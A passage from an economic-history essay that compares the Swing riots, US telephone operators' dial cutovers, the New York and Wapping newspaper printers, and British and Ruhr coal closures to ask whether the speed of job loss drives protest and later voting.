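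Two findings suggest that soil affected riots through machines rather than by other routes. Soil did not predict unrest before 1830, though there was little unrest to predict, with only 679 recorded arsons and attacks on machines in more than 70 years, compared with some 3,000 incidents in under three years from 1830. Other routes would also have to account for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before the estimated effect of machines lost statistical significance. The evidence that threshing machines made riots more likely is good, and better than the evidence on how many riots each machine caused. It also weakens the view of Mokyr and colleagues that fear of machines mattered little, at least for 1830.

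The link between machines and riots was much weaker where labourers had access to other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and found the link only a third as strong in the nearer half. Their working paper gives the figures as 0.17 riots per machine in the nearer half and 0.54 in the farther half. The link was stronger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers no cow or garden plot to fall back on.

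The paper calls these comparisons suggestive because the soil method does not work well on half the sample, so they rest on simple correlations. Parishes near the big manufacturing towns were also mostly in the north and the Midlands, where farm wages were higher. The gap between near and far parishes narrows but doesn't disappear after adjusting for regional differences.

### Did speed matter?

Caprettini and Voth conclude that the riots show how "rapid, regionally concentrated job losses" can lead to political instability and violence. Their data support "regionally concentrated" but provide little evidence about "rapid", because they count the machines on record in each parish by July 1830, which measures size. A parish whose farmers bought a thresher in 1803 counts the same as one whose farmers bought theirs in 1829. Caprettini and Voth contrast threshing with the gradual loss of jobs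 among telephone operators and secretaries, but they note that those losses also affected a much smaller part of the workforce, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of size.

Some evidence suggests that the accumulated loss mattered more than its pace. According to an article for the British Newspaper Archive, the data began with 95 threshers from the farming surveys of the 1810s. Parishes with a machine on that list saw significantly more riots in 1830, about two decades later. If only the pace of recent change had mattered, labourers in these parishes should have been among the calmest by then. This isn't conclusive, however, because the same farmers may have gone on buying machines.

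Voth and Caprettini also track unrest by decade in their working paper. Parishes with threshing machines had no more arson and machine-breaking than others in the 1800s and 1810s, but they had about 0.15 more incidents per machine in the 1820s and 0.2 more in 1830–32. This pattern is equally consistent with a backlash against the pace of change, since machines spread faster after 1810, and against its size, since there were more machines by the 1820s. Because the advertisements are dated, a researcher could in principle compare parishes that had the same number of machines by 1830 but adopted them at different times. However, most advertisements show only that a farm already had a machine, not when the farmer bought it.

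The riots began in August 1830, when the harvest was poor, the spring and summer had been unusually wet, and news was arriving of revolutions in France and Belgium. Neither the pace nor the size of technological change explains why they began then rather than five years earlier. In *Kill the machines* (2020), an American Economic Association article about the research, Voth compares the riots to a forest fire. He says someone will always throw a match, and the question is why the forest was dry. Threshing machines were one of the underlying causes, along with enclosure and overstretched poor relief.

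The labourers' ability to adjust had also changed. During the wars with France, the army took many young men off the land, and threshing machines often did the work of men farmers could not find. After the wars ended in 1815, the soldiers came home and the population kept growing. Caprettini and Voth find more riots in parishes that had fewer men relative to women in 1801, which they read as a sign that many men had gone to war and later returned. The same machine could do far more harm in 1830 than in 1810. Polanyi thought about enclosure in a similar way, as a race between change and adjustment. The riots died down in the spring of 1831, when farms needed workers again. Caprettini and Voth think this demand did much to end them, which also suggests that a lack of other work had contributed to the riots.

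The riots also spread from village to village, which makes it harder to treat each parish as a separate test. Places nearer to the first riots had more riots, whatever machines they used. A parish with one thresher might riot because a crowd arrived from the next village, while a similar parish 200 miles away might stay quiet.

The table sets the four groups side by side, with the pace of loss where figures allow an estimate.

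| Group | Workers | Period and pace of loss | Main violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters | About 30,000 frames in 1812 | No loss by 1844; frames increased | About 1,000 frames broken, 1811–12 |
| Yorkshire croppers | 3,378 in 1817 | 1806–17, roughly 4% a year | Attacks on mills, 1812 |
| Cotton hand-loom weavers | About 240,000 in 1830 | 1830–50, 8% a year; pay fell from about 1805 | About 1,000 power looms broken, 1826 |
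| Farm labourers | About 745,000 in 1831 | Part of their winter work, mostly 1810–30; pace unknown | More than 3,000 incidents, 1830–32 |

The knitters and the croppers broke machines at the same time, though only the croppers were losing their trade to machines. The weavers lost jobs about twice as fast as the croppers, but only after their loom-breaking had ended. The outbreaks of 1811–12, 1826 and 1830 each combined a sudden shortage of work or a bad harvest with a grievance that had been building for years. If speed mattered in these cases, it was more the speed at which wages and work fell during a slump than the speed at which machines spread. The comparison covers only four groups and relies on rough estimates, so it can't rule out that faster mechanisation would have brought more violence.

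### What followed the riots

The government sent troops to suppress the Swing riots, and special courts sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities executed 19 of them and transported most of the rest to Australia. Some magistrates, notably in Norfolk, had urged farmers to give up their threshing machines. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, rebuked these magistrates in December 1830 and told them to protect machines like any other property. The riots therefore did not reverse government policy on the machines themselves.

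The riots may have helped to change the political system. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats in Parliament to the growing industrial cities and raised the share of the English population with a vote from 2–3% to 4–6%. The general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on the bill, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Most of the riots took place after the previous election, in the summer of 1830, and before this one, so Aidt and Franck could test whether places close to the riots swung towards the Whigs.

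Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how it had voted in 1826. The riots did not predict the result in 1830, before most of them had happened, as they would have if rioters had simply been more active in Whig areas. Across England, the Whig share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of this rise. However, they estimate that the riots lifted the Whig share in the average constituency to 48.1%, which is 5.2 of the 13.7 points, or 38%.

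They also used an instrumental variable, the walking time to each constituency from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots on 3 August. Riots spread along the roads, so constituencies closer to Sevenoaks had more of them. This method and a comparison of matched constituencies gave effects two to five times as large. But distance from Kent could be related to something else that changed how people voted in those months, and they acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule this out.

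The people who voted for reform feared the rioters and did not share their aims, and the act gave the labourers no vote. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, when the bill passed by 302 to 301. They found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on how members voted, but unrest in the countryside had none. Rural riots seem to have influenced nearby voters more than the politicians in London.

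Farmers in the riot areas may also have bought fewer machines afterwards. Voth and Caprettini's working paper compares parishes within 35 kilometres of a Swing attack on a threshing machine. Between 1832 and 1853, parishes at an average distance from an attack adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where one had taken place. In a wider sample, parishes at the average distance of about 32 kilometres also had a third more inventors registering patents than parishes with an attack. Neither result appears in the published article or in a December 2019 draft of *Rage against the machines*. The journal publishes only short articles, so Voth and Caprettini may have cut the results for space.

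The finding calls for caution because it again depends on newspaper advertisements, and a farmer who had seen his neighbour's barn burn might have kept quiet about owning a thresher. Riot areas also had plenty of cheap labour, which gave farmers less reason to buy machines whether or not they were afraid. Still, the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that threshing machines never came back on their old scale, and Mokyr and colleagues regard Swing as one of the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation.

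## Telephone operators and newspaper printers

American telephone companies had to tell customers the exact day to start dialling their own calls, and local newspapers printed it. Nobody recorded when most English farmers bought their threshing machines, so historians can't say how fast labourers lost their winter work. Newspaper printers lost their work to the same technology slowly in New York and almost overnight in London, which allows a comparison between the two cities.

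### One city at a time

In the early twentieth century, most Americans placed telephone calls through an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, and most were young. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that 4% of young, white, American-born working women had the job in 1920. Most operators worked for AT&T, which ran the bulk of the country's telephones through regional companies. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. The dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected.

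Inventors had automatic telephone switching working by the 1890s, but AT&T's engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917, when growth was making switchboards too complex and too expensive to staff. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but did not reach the last of them until 1978. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019) describes how the women who worked as operators kept their jobs for decades after the technology arrived. The census counted 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, and ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history site, gives a peak of more than 350,000 at AT&T in the late 1940s.

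Within a single city, the change was abrupt. The local company spent two or three years getting permission from regulators, installing equipment, and handing out dial telephones and new directories. Then, in a few minutes, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new machines. AT&T expected this to remove up to 80% of operators in large cities, leaving the rest to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

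### What the operators lost

Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates of these switches, known as cutovers, from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dialling by 1940, usually all at once. Using the full censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared changes in each city after its cutover with changes over the same years in cities of similar size that still relied on operators. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. The lost jobs made up nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city.

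To find out what became of the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,500 of them from one census to the next. Because women often changed their names when they married, the researchers traced them through family trees that people had posted on a genealogy website. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

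Even in cities without a cutover, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. A cutover lowered that share by 8 percentage points. Women over 25 did worst, and were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators a decade later and about 7 points less likely to have any job at all. Former operators of all ages who were still working had ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. That figure compares the typical pay of occupations, so it misses anyone who earned less than was usual for her new job. A US government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 displaced operators for a year. The telephone company took back 18, and another 33 found work elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

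The young women who came after them seem to have lost much less. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who had a job barely changed after a cutover, rising by 0.03 percentage points, although operator jobs equal to 0.66% of the group had disappeared. More of them became waitresses, typists and secretaries, and growth in those occupations made up for nearly nine-tenths of the lost operator jobs. Most of the new typing and secretarial work was in industries that had not employed such workers locally before.

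The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite rule out that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work, though the growth of other occupations makes that unlikely. Employment did fall after cutovers in cities that the Depression hit hardest, and cities dominated by manufacturing, which then employed mostly men, were slower to make up the loss.

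### Why so little protest followed

In April 1919, 8,000 telephone operators went on strike across New England and won in less than a week, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Rose Finkelstein leads successful strike*. They wanted higher pay, an end to shifts split by a three-hour unpaid break, and the right to bargain collectively. The strike was not about dialling. Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, claims that it persuaded the company to reduce its dependence on operators. It may have helped, but AT&T's engineers had recommended dialling machines two years earlier.

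A second New England strike failed in 1923. Simons (1923), in *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine*, a report for a left-wing newspaper, wrote that the company was already installing automatic telephones and would find it convenient to be rid of the union. In the early 1920s, employer-controlled company unions replaced the operators' independent ones. When most cities switched to dialling, the women no longer had an independent union to call a strike.

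They also had less reason to call one than most workers who lose a trade. According to AT&T's internal memos, operator turnover was up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose 78% of its operators in three years, about as long as it took to prepare a cutover. At the 4% rate in the worked example, it would lose 12%. Exchanges needed staff until the last day, so companies had to keep hiring, but they could fill vacancies with women who knew the job was temporary. In 1920 more than two-thirds of operators were 25 or younger, and many would have left within a few years anyway. The women over 25, who lost the most, were a minority.

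People at the time expected women to leave work when they married, and male union leaders gave the strikers of 1919 little support. But sex probably mattered less than age and length of service. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021), a chapter on New York's declining industries, describes a 1954 fight at the American Safety Razor factory in Brooklyn, which employed 1,400 people, 85% of them women and most of them over forty. When the company announced a move to Virginia, 600 workers occupied the factory for two weeks.

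Other features of the cutovers made resistance unlikely. Each one affected few of a town's workers, and the telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the displaced women. Because cities switched years apart, operators in Lawrence and Lowell did not face job losses at the same time.

The operators' case is good evidence that abrupt job loss does not provoke backlash by itself, and it fits Polanyi's argument about the rate of adjustment. It is weaker evidence of how much the women resisted, because Feigenbaum and Gross recorded unions and strikes only up to 1920, before nearly all the cutovers, and did not study voting. Small local protests could have gone unnoticed.

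### New York's printers and the 1974 agreement

For most of the twentieth century, newspapers set their text on Linotype machines. An operator typed on a keyboard, and the machine cast each line in molten metal. From the 1950s, computerised systems could set type photographically with far fewer people. New York's printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, whose leader, Bertram Powers, kept the new machines out for more than a decade.

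Powers began by leading the printers out on strike in December 1962. Other papers shut down in response, and New York went 114 days without its main newspapers. 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever* puts the cost at more than $100 million for the papers and $50 million for their 19,000 employees. Within five years, four of the city's dailies had closed or merged, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bertram A. Powers, 84; led strike against eight New York papers* notes that Powers's critics blamed the strike. The settlement raised wages and allowed only limited use of automated equipment.

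In 1965 the publishers went further and gave the printers a veto over new automation equipment. The publishers soon regretted it, according to Time's *Another Blackout in New York*. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages, and the owner gave up the computer, Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported. This reversal was by a company rather than a government, but it shows how much power the printers had.

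The printers lost most of that power in May 1974, when they struck the Daily News and found that it could print two million papers a day without them. History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike* quotes this account from an article by the journalist Scott Sherman. During the strike, Powers crumpled the first printing plate made from the paper's automated type, and police briefly arrested him. Time's *Powers Play* compared him to the Luddites.

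Yet two months later he got a deal that guaranteed printers' jobs for life. On 29 July 1974 the Times, the Daily News and other papers won the right to automate typesetting completely. In return they guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The printers approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported.

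This is automation by negotiated attrition, in which the employer may install what it likes but can't dismiss the people who already hold the jobs. Similar bargains appeared elsewhere. A Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) bulletin covers a guaranteed annual wage for New York's dockers, and German manufacturers later relied on reduced hiring when they introduced industrial robots. In 1978 New York's pressmen, who ran the printing presses, reached a comparable outline agreement after 65 days on strike. The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978) reported that it combined job guarantees for regular pressmen with the publishers' right to cut the workforce.

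Because of the guarantee, jobs disappeared more slowly than the technology changed. The Times used its 160 Linotype machines for the last time on 2 July 1978 and switched to photographic typesetting the next day. The change was nearly as sudden as a telephone cutover, but the printers it made unnecessary stayed on the payroll. One of them was still there in 2012, when Sherman wrote.

Much of the harm fell on young people who might have become printers, because the deal left the union almost no way to bring new members into the composing rooms. Its membership collapsed, and in 1987 Local 6 merged into the Communications Workers of America, according to SNAC, a catalogue of archival records. Freeman finds the same pattern among New York's dockers and other blue-collar workers, whose unions had some success protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for the next generation.

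The printers' agreement therefore placed the losses on future recruits rather than current printers, whereas the telephone cutovers hurt the women already employed and seem to have spared their successors. The agreement also suggests a reason why attrition meets little political opposition. A young person whom the composing room never hires may not know that he has lost anything, while a printer who loses his job knows it and has a union and workmates.

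### Wapping, 1986

In the mid-1980s, the national newspapers in and around London's Fleet Street still used Linotype machines. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which owned the Times, the Sunday Times, the Sun and the News of the World, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London. On 24 January 1986 its print workers went on strike over the planned move. The company immediately dismissed about 5,500 people and began printing at Wapping, where members of the electricians' union ran the machines.

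According to *The Wapping Dispute*, by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, 670 printers at Wapping did work that had employed 6,800 in Fleet Street, a cut of 90%. At an attrition rate of 4% a year, a cut that large would have taken about 57 years. Some of the cut may reflect generous staffing agreements in Fleet Street rather than the new technology.

News International saved money by dismissing the workers during a strike. Its lawyers had advised that workers sacked then could not claim redundancy pay or compensation for unfair dismissal. *Wapping dispute*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the saving at an estimated £40 million, or roughly £7,000 for each person dismissed. The company later paid some money in a settlement with the unions.

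Crowds of pickets gathered outside the plant and tried to stop the lorries leaving. Police in riot gear and on horseback kept the road open and made 1,262 arrests. History & Policy (2011) reports an argument that the print unions wanted a settlement throughout, while Murdoch was in no hurry because a public defeat for the unions suited him. News International also went to court over the mass picketing and over attempts to get other workers to boycott its papers, which recent laws had made illegal. The unions gave up in February 1987, after 54 weeks. By then they faced contempt proceedings that could have bankrupted them, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

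They won nothing from the government, since Margaret Thatcher was already planning further restrictions on unions. Blissett (2016) writes in *Fatally Divided* that many other newspaper employers stopped recognising the two print unions afterwards. The dismissed printers also had poor job prospects, because more than three million people in Britain were out of work.

### Do the printers' cases isolate speed?

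At first sight, New York and London offer a neat test of whether speed matters. The same technology eliminated nearly all newspaper printers' jobs in both cities, but at very different speeds, and the reaction was more violent where the change was faster.

| Case | Jobs lost | Pace of job loss | Terms | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators in smaller US cities | 50–80% of young operators' jobs | At once in each city | Some help finding work | No known strike against dialling |
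| New York printers | Nearly all, including 1,785 guaranteed jobs | Over decades, as printers left | Jobs for life | 114-day stoppage in 1962–63; short strike in 1974 |
| News International printers | About 5,500 dismissed | One day | No redundancy pay at first | 54 weeks of picketing; 1,262 arrests |

But the two groups of printers differed in almost everything else that could affect a dispute. The New York men had guaranteed wages until they retired, and the London men had no such guarantee. New York's publishers negotiated and its printers voted, whereas News International prepared its new plant in secret. The New York union was free to strike under American law, but British law had just made the London unions' strongest tactics illegal. The Wapping dispute also began less than a year after the defeat of the miners' strike, under a government that welcomed another union defeat. Any of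 these differences could explain the bitterness at Wapping, even if speed played no part.

New York was not peaceful either. The stoppage of 1962–63 kept about 19,000 people from work for 114 days, and the Wapping dispute kept about 5,500 people out for 54 weeks. Each comes to roughly two million person-days, though the comparison is rough because many of those idle in New York were not printers. New York's workers did most of their fighting before the machines arrived, and their early victories won the delay.

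The pace depended partly on how much power the workers had. Sherman points out in *The Long Goodbye* that newspapers that kept unions out, such as the Los Angeles Times, rushed to install the new computers, while those with union contracts met fierce resistance. Comparing fast adopters with slow ones would therefore also mean comparing weak unions with strong ones.

Freeman's history contains a pair that is closer in some respects, since both cases come from the same city and period. Employment in New York's clothing industry fell from 340,700 in 1950 to 241,300 in 1965, or about 2.3% a year, although cheaper labour elsewhere caused the losses rather than new machines. The main garment union mostly accepted lower pay to keep the work in the city. Its dressmakers struck in 1958, for the first time in 25 years, but they did so because employers were ignoring their contracts. Hourly pay in the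 industry went from ten cents above the city's manufacturing average in 1950 to 22 cents below it in 1965.

American Safety Razor planned to close its whole factory within a year, and workers occupied it even though the company had offered severance pay, early retirement and help with moving. The company then withdrew its offer. Six months after the factory closed, 74% of the union members who answered a survey were still unemployed. The contrast with the garment workers fits the idea that faster change provokes more backlash, but the razor workers' union had already struck twice in the previous three years, and the garment union's leaders believed in moderation.

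To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare workers who suffered equal losses at different speeds and had the same compensation, union rights and alternative work. The reason for the difference in speed would have to be unrelated to how likely the workers were to resist. Researchers would also have to record strikes, votes and policy changes in the same way everywhere, including places where none occurred.

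The telephone system comes closest to separating the speed of a change from its size. Population was the best predictor of when a city switched to dial service, but similar cities sometimes switched years apart because regional managers made different decisions. Almost all the smaller cities switched equally suddenly, though, so they provide no evidence about the effects of a gradual change. Cities of more than 100,000 people did convert gradually, one exchange at a time, and Feigenbaum and Gross found similar effects on employment there. Nobody seems to have compared protest or voting between the smaller and larger cities, and a difference would be hard to interpret because large cities had more unions and more jobs of other kinds.

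## Coal mining in Britain and the Ruhr

Britain's coal miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures less than a year before the Wapping dispute began. Over the following decade, their industry shed more than nine-tenths of its remaining jobs. West Germany's hard-coal industry also lost nearly all its jobs, but it took until 2018 and dismissed hardly anyone. Most of its mines were in the Ruhr, a belt of industrial cities that includes Essen, Dortmund and Gelsenkirchen. Election results from both countries' coalfields can also show how politics looked decades after the closures.

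Machines caused only some of the job losses in British coal mining. Collieries employed 688,000 men to produce 207 million tonnes of coal in 1950, and 229,000 to produce 112 million in 1980, according to Hansard (1981), the record of Britain's Parliament. At the 1950 rate of 301 tonnes per man, the 1980 output would have needed 372,000 men. By that reckoning, falling output accounts for 316,000 of the 459,000 lost jobs, and higher output per man, much of it due to machines, for the other 143,000.

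German mines went through a similar mix of changes. *Produktivität und negative Rationalisierung im deutschen Steinkohlenbergbau 1948-2018* (Jopp 2021) reports that fully mechanised cutting rose from about 10% of production in 1956 to 90% in 1969. But German coal was also deep and expensive to mine, and from the late 1950s it lost customers to cheap American coal, then to oil and gas.

The coalfields are a fair test of whether pace matters, since a miner who loses his job to cheap oil needs new work as much as one replaced by a machine. They are weaker evidence about resistance to technology, because a particular employer decides to close each pit. In Britain that employer was the state, which gave miners an obvious opponent.

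### How fast the jobs went

| Year | Britain, deep mines | West German hard coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 710,000 | More than 600,000 |
| 1960 | 607,000 | 490,000 |
| 1970 | 290,000 | about 253,000 |
| 1980 | 237,000 | about 187,000 |
| 1990 | 49,000 | about 130,000 |
| 2000 | 9,000 | 58,000 |
| 2018 | None | 4,120 |

The British figures to 2000 come from Hansard (2004), and the 2015 closure date for the last deep mine comes from Our World in Data. The German peak comes from *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (2019), and the German figures for 1960 and 2000 come from Wehling, in *Bergbaureviere und Strukturwandel*. The last German figure comes from Agora Energiewende's *Direkt Beschäftigte im Braun- und Steinkohlesektor zum Ende des Jahres 2018*. The other figures are the coal industry's own statistics. The Ruhr had about 80% of the German workforce until the late 1990s.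 The British series falls by 65,000 between 1980 and 1981, probably because officials changed whom they counted, so the table exaggerates the losses of the 1980s.

Hansard (1996) gives a consistent count of underground miners, which fell from 148,000 in March 1984 to 10,000 in March 1994, an average of 23.6% a year. Natural attrition of 4% a year would have accounted for only about a sixth of that rate.

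German coal mining employment fell somewhat faster than Britain's between 1957 and 1968. By Jopp's count, which is narrower than the one in the table, it fell from 569,000 to 214,500, or 8.5% a year, compared with 6.7% a year in Britain. The countries diverged later. Between 1970 and 1990, German mining jobs fell by only about 3% a year, which attrition of 4% a year could have covered without any dismissals.

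### How Britain closed its pits

The state-owned National Coal Board closed hundreds of pits in the 1960s and moved many of the miners to other pits. *Fighting for the soul of coal* describes the "Great Demonstration" that the National Union of Mineworkers held in London in November 1967 against forecasts of more closures. The union did not call a national strike until 1972. That strike and another in 1974 were formally about pay, though anger at closures contributed to both.

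In March 1984 the Board announced that it would close about 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs within a year. The union's president, Arthur Scargill, said the real plan was much bigger. Cabinet papers released in 2014 showed that he was largely right, since the Board's chairman had proposed closing 75 pits in three years and cutting the workforce from 202,000 to 138,000. Most miners stayed on strike for a year, but the union held no national ballot, and most men in Nottinghamshire kept working. Police made more than 11,000 arrests. The strikers went back in March 1985 without an agreement.

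The closures then sped up. According to *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022), a third of the mines shut in 1985 and 1986, and only 26 of the more than 200 open at the start of the 1980s were still working when the government privatised the industry in 1994. Most departures were formally voluntary, because the Board offered men who agreed to go £1,000 for each year of service. When the government announced in October 1992 that 31 of the 50 remaining pits would close, huge crowds marched in London and ministers postponed many of the closures. Most of those pits still shut soon afterwards.

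### The German system and its cost

German governments set out to manage the decline, and a law that took effect in September 1963 gave them tools to do so, as Deutsches Bergbau-Museum Bochum's *Zechenstilllegungen im Ruhrgebiet* explains. In 1968 most of the Ruhr's mining companies merged into one, Ruhrkohle AG, which could close a pit and send its miners to another. From the early 1970s, underground miners could retire at about 50 on a state-funded allowance that lasted until their pension began. Ruhrkohle also retrained younger men for other trades. Power companies agreed to burn German coal, and a surcharge on their customers' electricity bills helped cover the extra cost.

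German coal cost more than imported coal from 1964 on, but subsidies kept production close to consumption until 1990, according to Coal Transitions' *Coal transition in Germany* (2018). The government then cut the subsidies gradually, and in 2007 it agreed with the mining states and the union to end them in 2018.

Miners had a great deal of influence over how the Ruhr's coal industry declined. More than 90% belonged to the union, which was close to the Social Democratic Party, and a co-determination law gave workers' representatives half the seats on mining companies' supervisory boards. Politicians also wanted to keep the process under control, according to europa.blog (2018). The pits employed 435,000 people in 1950, and at least as many others worked in businesses that depended on them, so fear of unrest was one reason the decline was slow. Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a left-wing foundation,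 describes these decades as a series of conflicts of interest rather than a smooth consensus.

According to Wehling, direct federal and state subsidies totaled DM170 billion (about €87 billion) between 1960 and 1996. Oei (2020) puts the total, including indirect support, at €330 billion or more, which is about €550,000 for each of the roughly 600,000 jobs that disappeared. This figure overstates the cost of slowing the decline, because the money also paid for coal that Germany used and for a domestic supply that governments valued after the oil crises of the 1970s. But Wehling notes that the motive shifted over time from energy supply to jobs.

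### What became of the miners and their towns

Rud and colleagues used a British earnings survey to follow 2,152 miners aged 25 to 55 who left the industry for good between 1979 and 1995. They matched each with a manufacturing worker of similar age, pay, hours and county. In the year after leaving, the miners' earnings were 80–90% lower relative to the matched workers, mainly because most had no job. Those in work earned about 40% less. Fifteen years later, the miners' earnings were still 20–30% lower.

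Over the fifteen years, with later years discounted, the losses totalled between four and six years' pay. An American study of mass layoffs, which Rud and colleagues cite, found losses of 1.7 years' pay over two decades. The highest British estimate is about £100,000 in 2000 prices. A man with twenty years' service who took the Board's offer in 1985 received £20,000, or roughly £36,000 in 2000 prices, which is about a third of that loss.

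The six-year estimate counts anyone missing from the survey as earning nothing, although some of these men were probably self-employed. Excluding men who did not return to paid work within four years lowers the estimate to four years. The method also can't show what the same men would have lost in a slower decline, since every miner in the sample left a collapsing industry. Miners' high pay before the closures, which was partly due to danger and a strong union, may explain part of the drop.

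Many miners never appeared in the unemployment figures. Rud and colleagues cite a study that found that only about 30% of the men who were miners in 1981 had a job ten years later, compared with 50% of men in general, and that about half described themselves as permanently sick or retired early. The closures also led to job losses outside mining. *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026) estimates that 0.4 to 1.2 other jobs are lost for each mining job. At that rate, the loss of 138,000 underground jobs between 1984 and 1994 would have led to the loss of another 55,000 to 166,000 jobs.

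No comparable estimate exists for the Ruhr's miners, but they must have lost far less than the British miners did, because most of them moved to another pit or went straight to early retirement. The effect on the region is harder to judge. WRI's *Germany* describes a success, with 22 universities by 2014, growth of 1.3% a year between 1957 and 2000, and little mass emigration. But *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* reports that older miners left the labour force for good and younger workers moved away. The population figures favour the second account. According to Regionalverband Ruhr's *Zuwanderung in der Metropole Ruhr* (2020), the Ruhr's population had been shrinking for many years, apart from a brief rise in 2014–16.

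Some cities also differ greatly from the average. Gelsenkirchen has one of the highest unemployment rates in Germany and one of the lowest life expectancies in the west of the country. Decades of dust and smoke contributed to the low life expectancy, as did lost work. Early retirement protected the men who held mining jobs, but as with the New York printers, it could not provide jobs for the next generation.

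### Unrest while the pits were closing

On the pace account, most of the protest should fall in the periods of fastest job loss.

| Country and period | Jobs lost per year | Other work | Main protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1957–68 | 8.5% | Plentiful until 1966 | March on Bonn, 1959; Ruhr marches, 1967 |
| Britain, 1957–68 | 6.7% | Plentiful | London demonstration, 1967 |
| West Germany, 1970–90 | 3% | Scarce from the mid-1970s | Mostly over steel, 1987–88 |
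| Britain, 1970–80 | 2% | Getting scarcer | National pay strikes, 1972 and 1974 |
| Britain, 1984–94 | 24% | Scarce | Year-long strike, 1984–85; London marches, 1992 |
| Germany, 1990–2000 | 8% | Scarce | Human chain and siege of Bonn, 1997 |

Germany fits that account fairly well. In 1959 some 60,000 miners marched through Bonn, then the capital. Protest over coal was quieter in the 1970s and 1980s, when the industry shrank more slowly. In February 1997, when the government was planning deep subsidy cuts, about 220,000 people formed a human chain across the Ruhr. In March miners blockaded Bonn's government quarter until ministers agreed to gentler cuts.

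Britain fits this pattern less well. The miners' union held its two successful national strikes in the decade when job losses were slowest. In the 1960s, mining jobs disappeared at about 7% a year, with one big demonstration and no national strike. The pace was about the same in the two years before the 1984 strike, but by then other work was harder to find. Unemployment in the 1960s was usually around 2%, and a displaced miner could often move to a modern pit or a car factory. By 1984 more than three million people were out of work. Polanyi's comparison of the pace of change with the pace of adjustment explains the difference between the two decades better than the pace of change alone.

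The miners struck before the fastest losses began, against closures that the Board had announced and others that they suspected, so fear of a rapid decline can cause unrest on its own. The strike also affected the pace of decline, because its defeat removed the main obstacle to closing pits. In Germany, the protests of 1997 won a slower decline. As with the newspaper printers, part of the difference in speed therefore came from who won the disputes.

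### Votes decades later

Unrest may depend on how fast people lose their jobs, and votes many years later on whether anything ever made up for the losses. If so, the Ruhr's slow decline would have prevented unrest at the time but not a radical vote later, and the Ruhr and Britain's coalfields should now vote similarly.

In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, most of the old industrial areas of England and Wales voted Leave by more than the average of 53%, and over half of them by 60% or more, according to RSA's *Brexit was driven by places left behind* (2016). Old industrial areas in Scotland all voted Remain, and the RSA suggests this was because of the Scottish National Party, which supported Remain. Yet Scotland's pits had closed faster than England's. Between March 1984 and March 1990, the number of underground miners fell from 11,000 to 1,000 in Scotland and from 120,000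 to 50,000 in England, according to Hansard (1996). The RSA's list includes steel and shipbuilding towns as well as coalfields, so the comparison is loose, but it is evidence against any simple link between fast closure and a Leave vote.

Labour's hold on the English coalfields weakened after that. The Conservatives won many former mining seats in the 2019 general election, and in May 2021 Labour lost many council seats across the Durham coalfield, according to Jacobin's *British Politics Still Lives in the Shadow of the Coal Mines* (2021). Reform UK, a radical-right party that campaigns against immigration, then replaced both. It reduced Labour to four seats on Durham's council in 2025. In May 2026 it went from no seats to 42 on the council in Barnsley, in the Yorkshire coalfield, while Labour fell from 48 to 11, UnHerd reported. Voters in former mining constituencies see politicians of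 every party as self-interested and corrupt, according to Hilhorst's *How the Labour heartlands lost their faith in politics* (2025).

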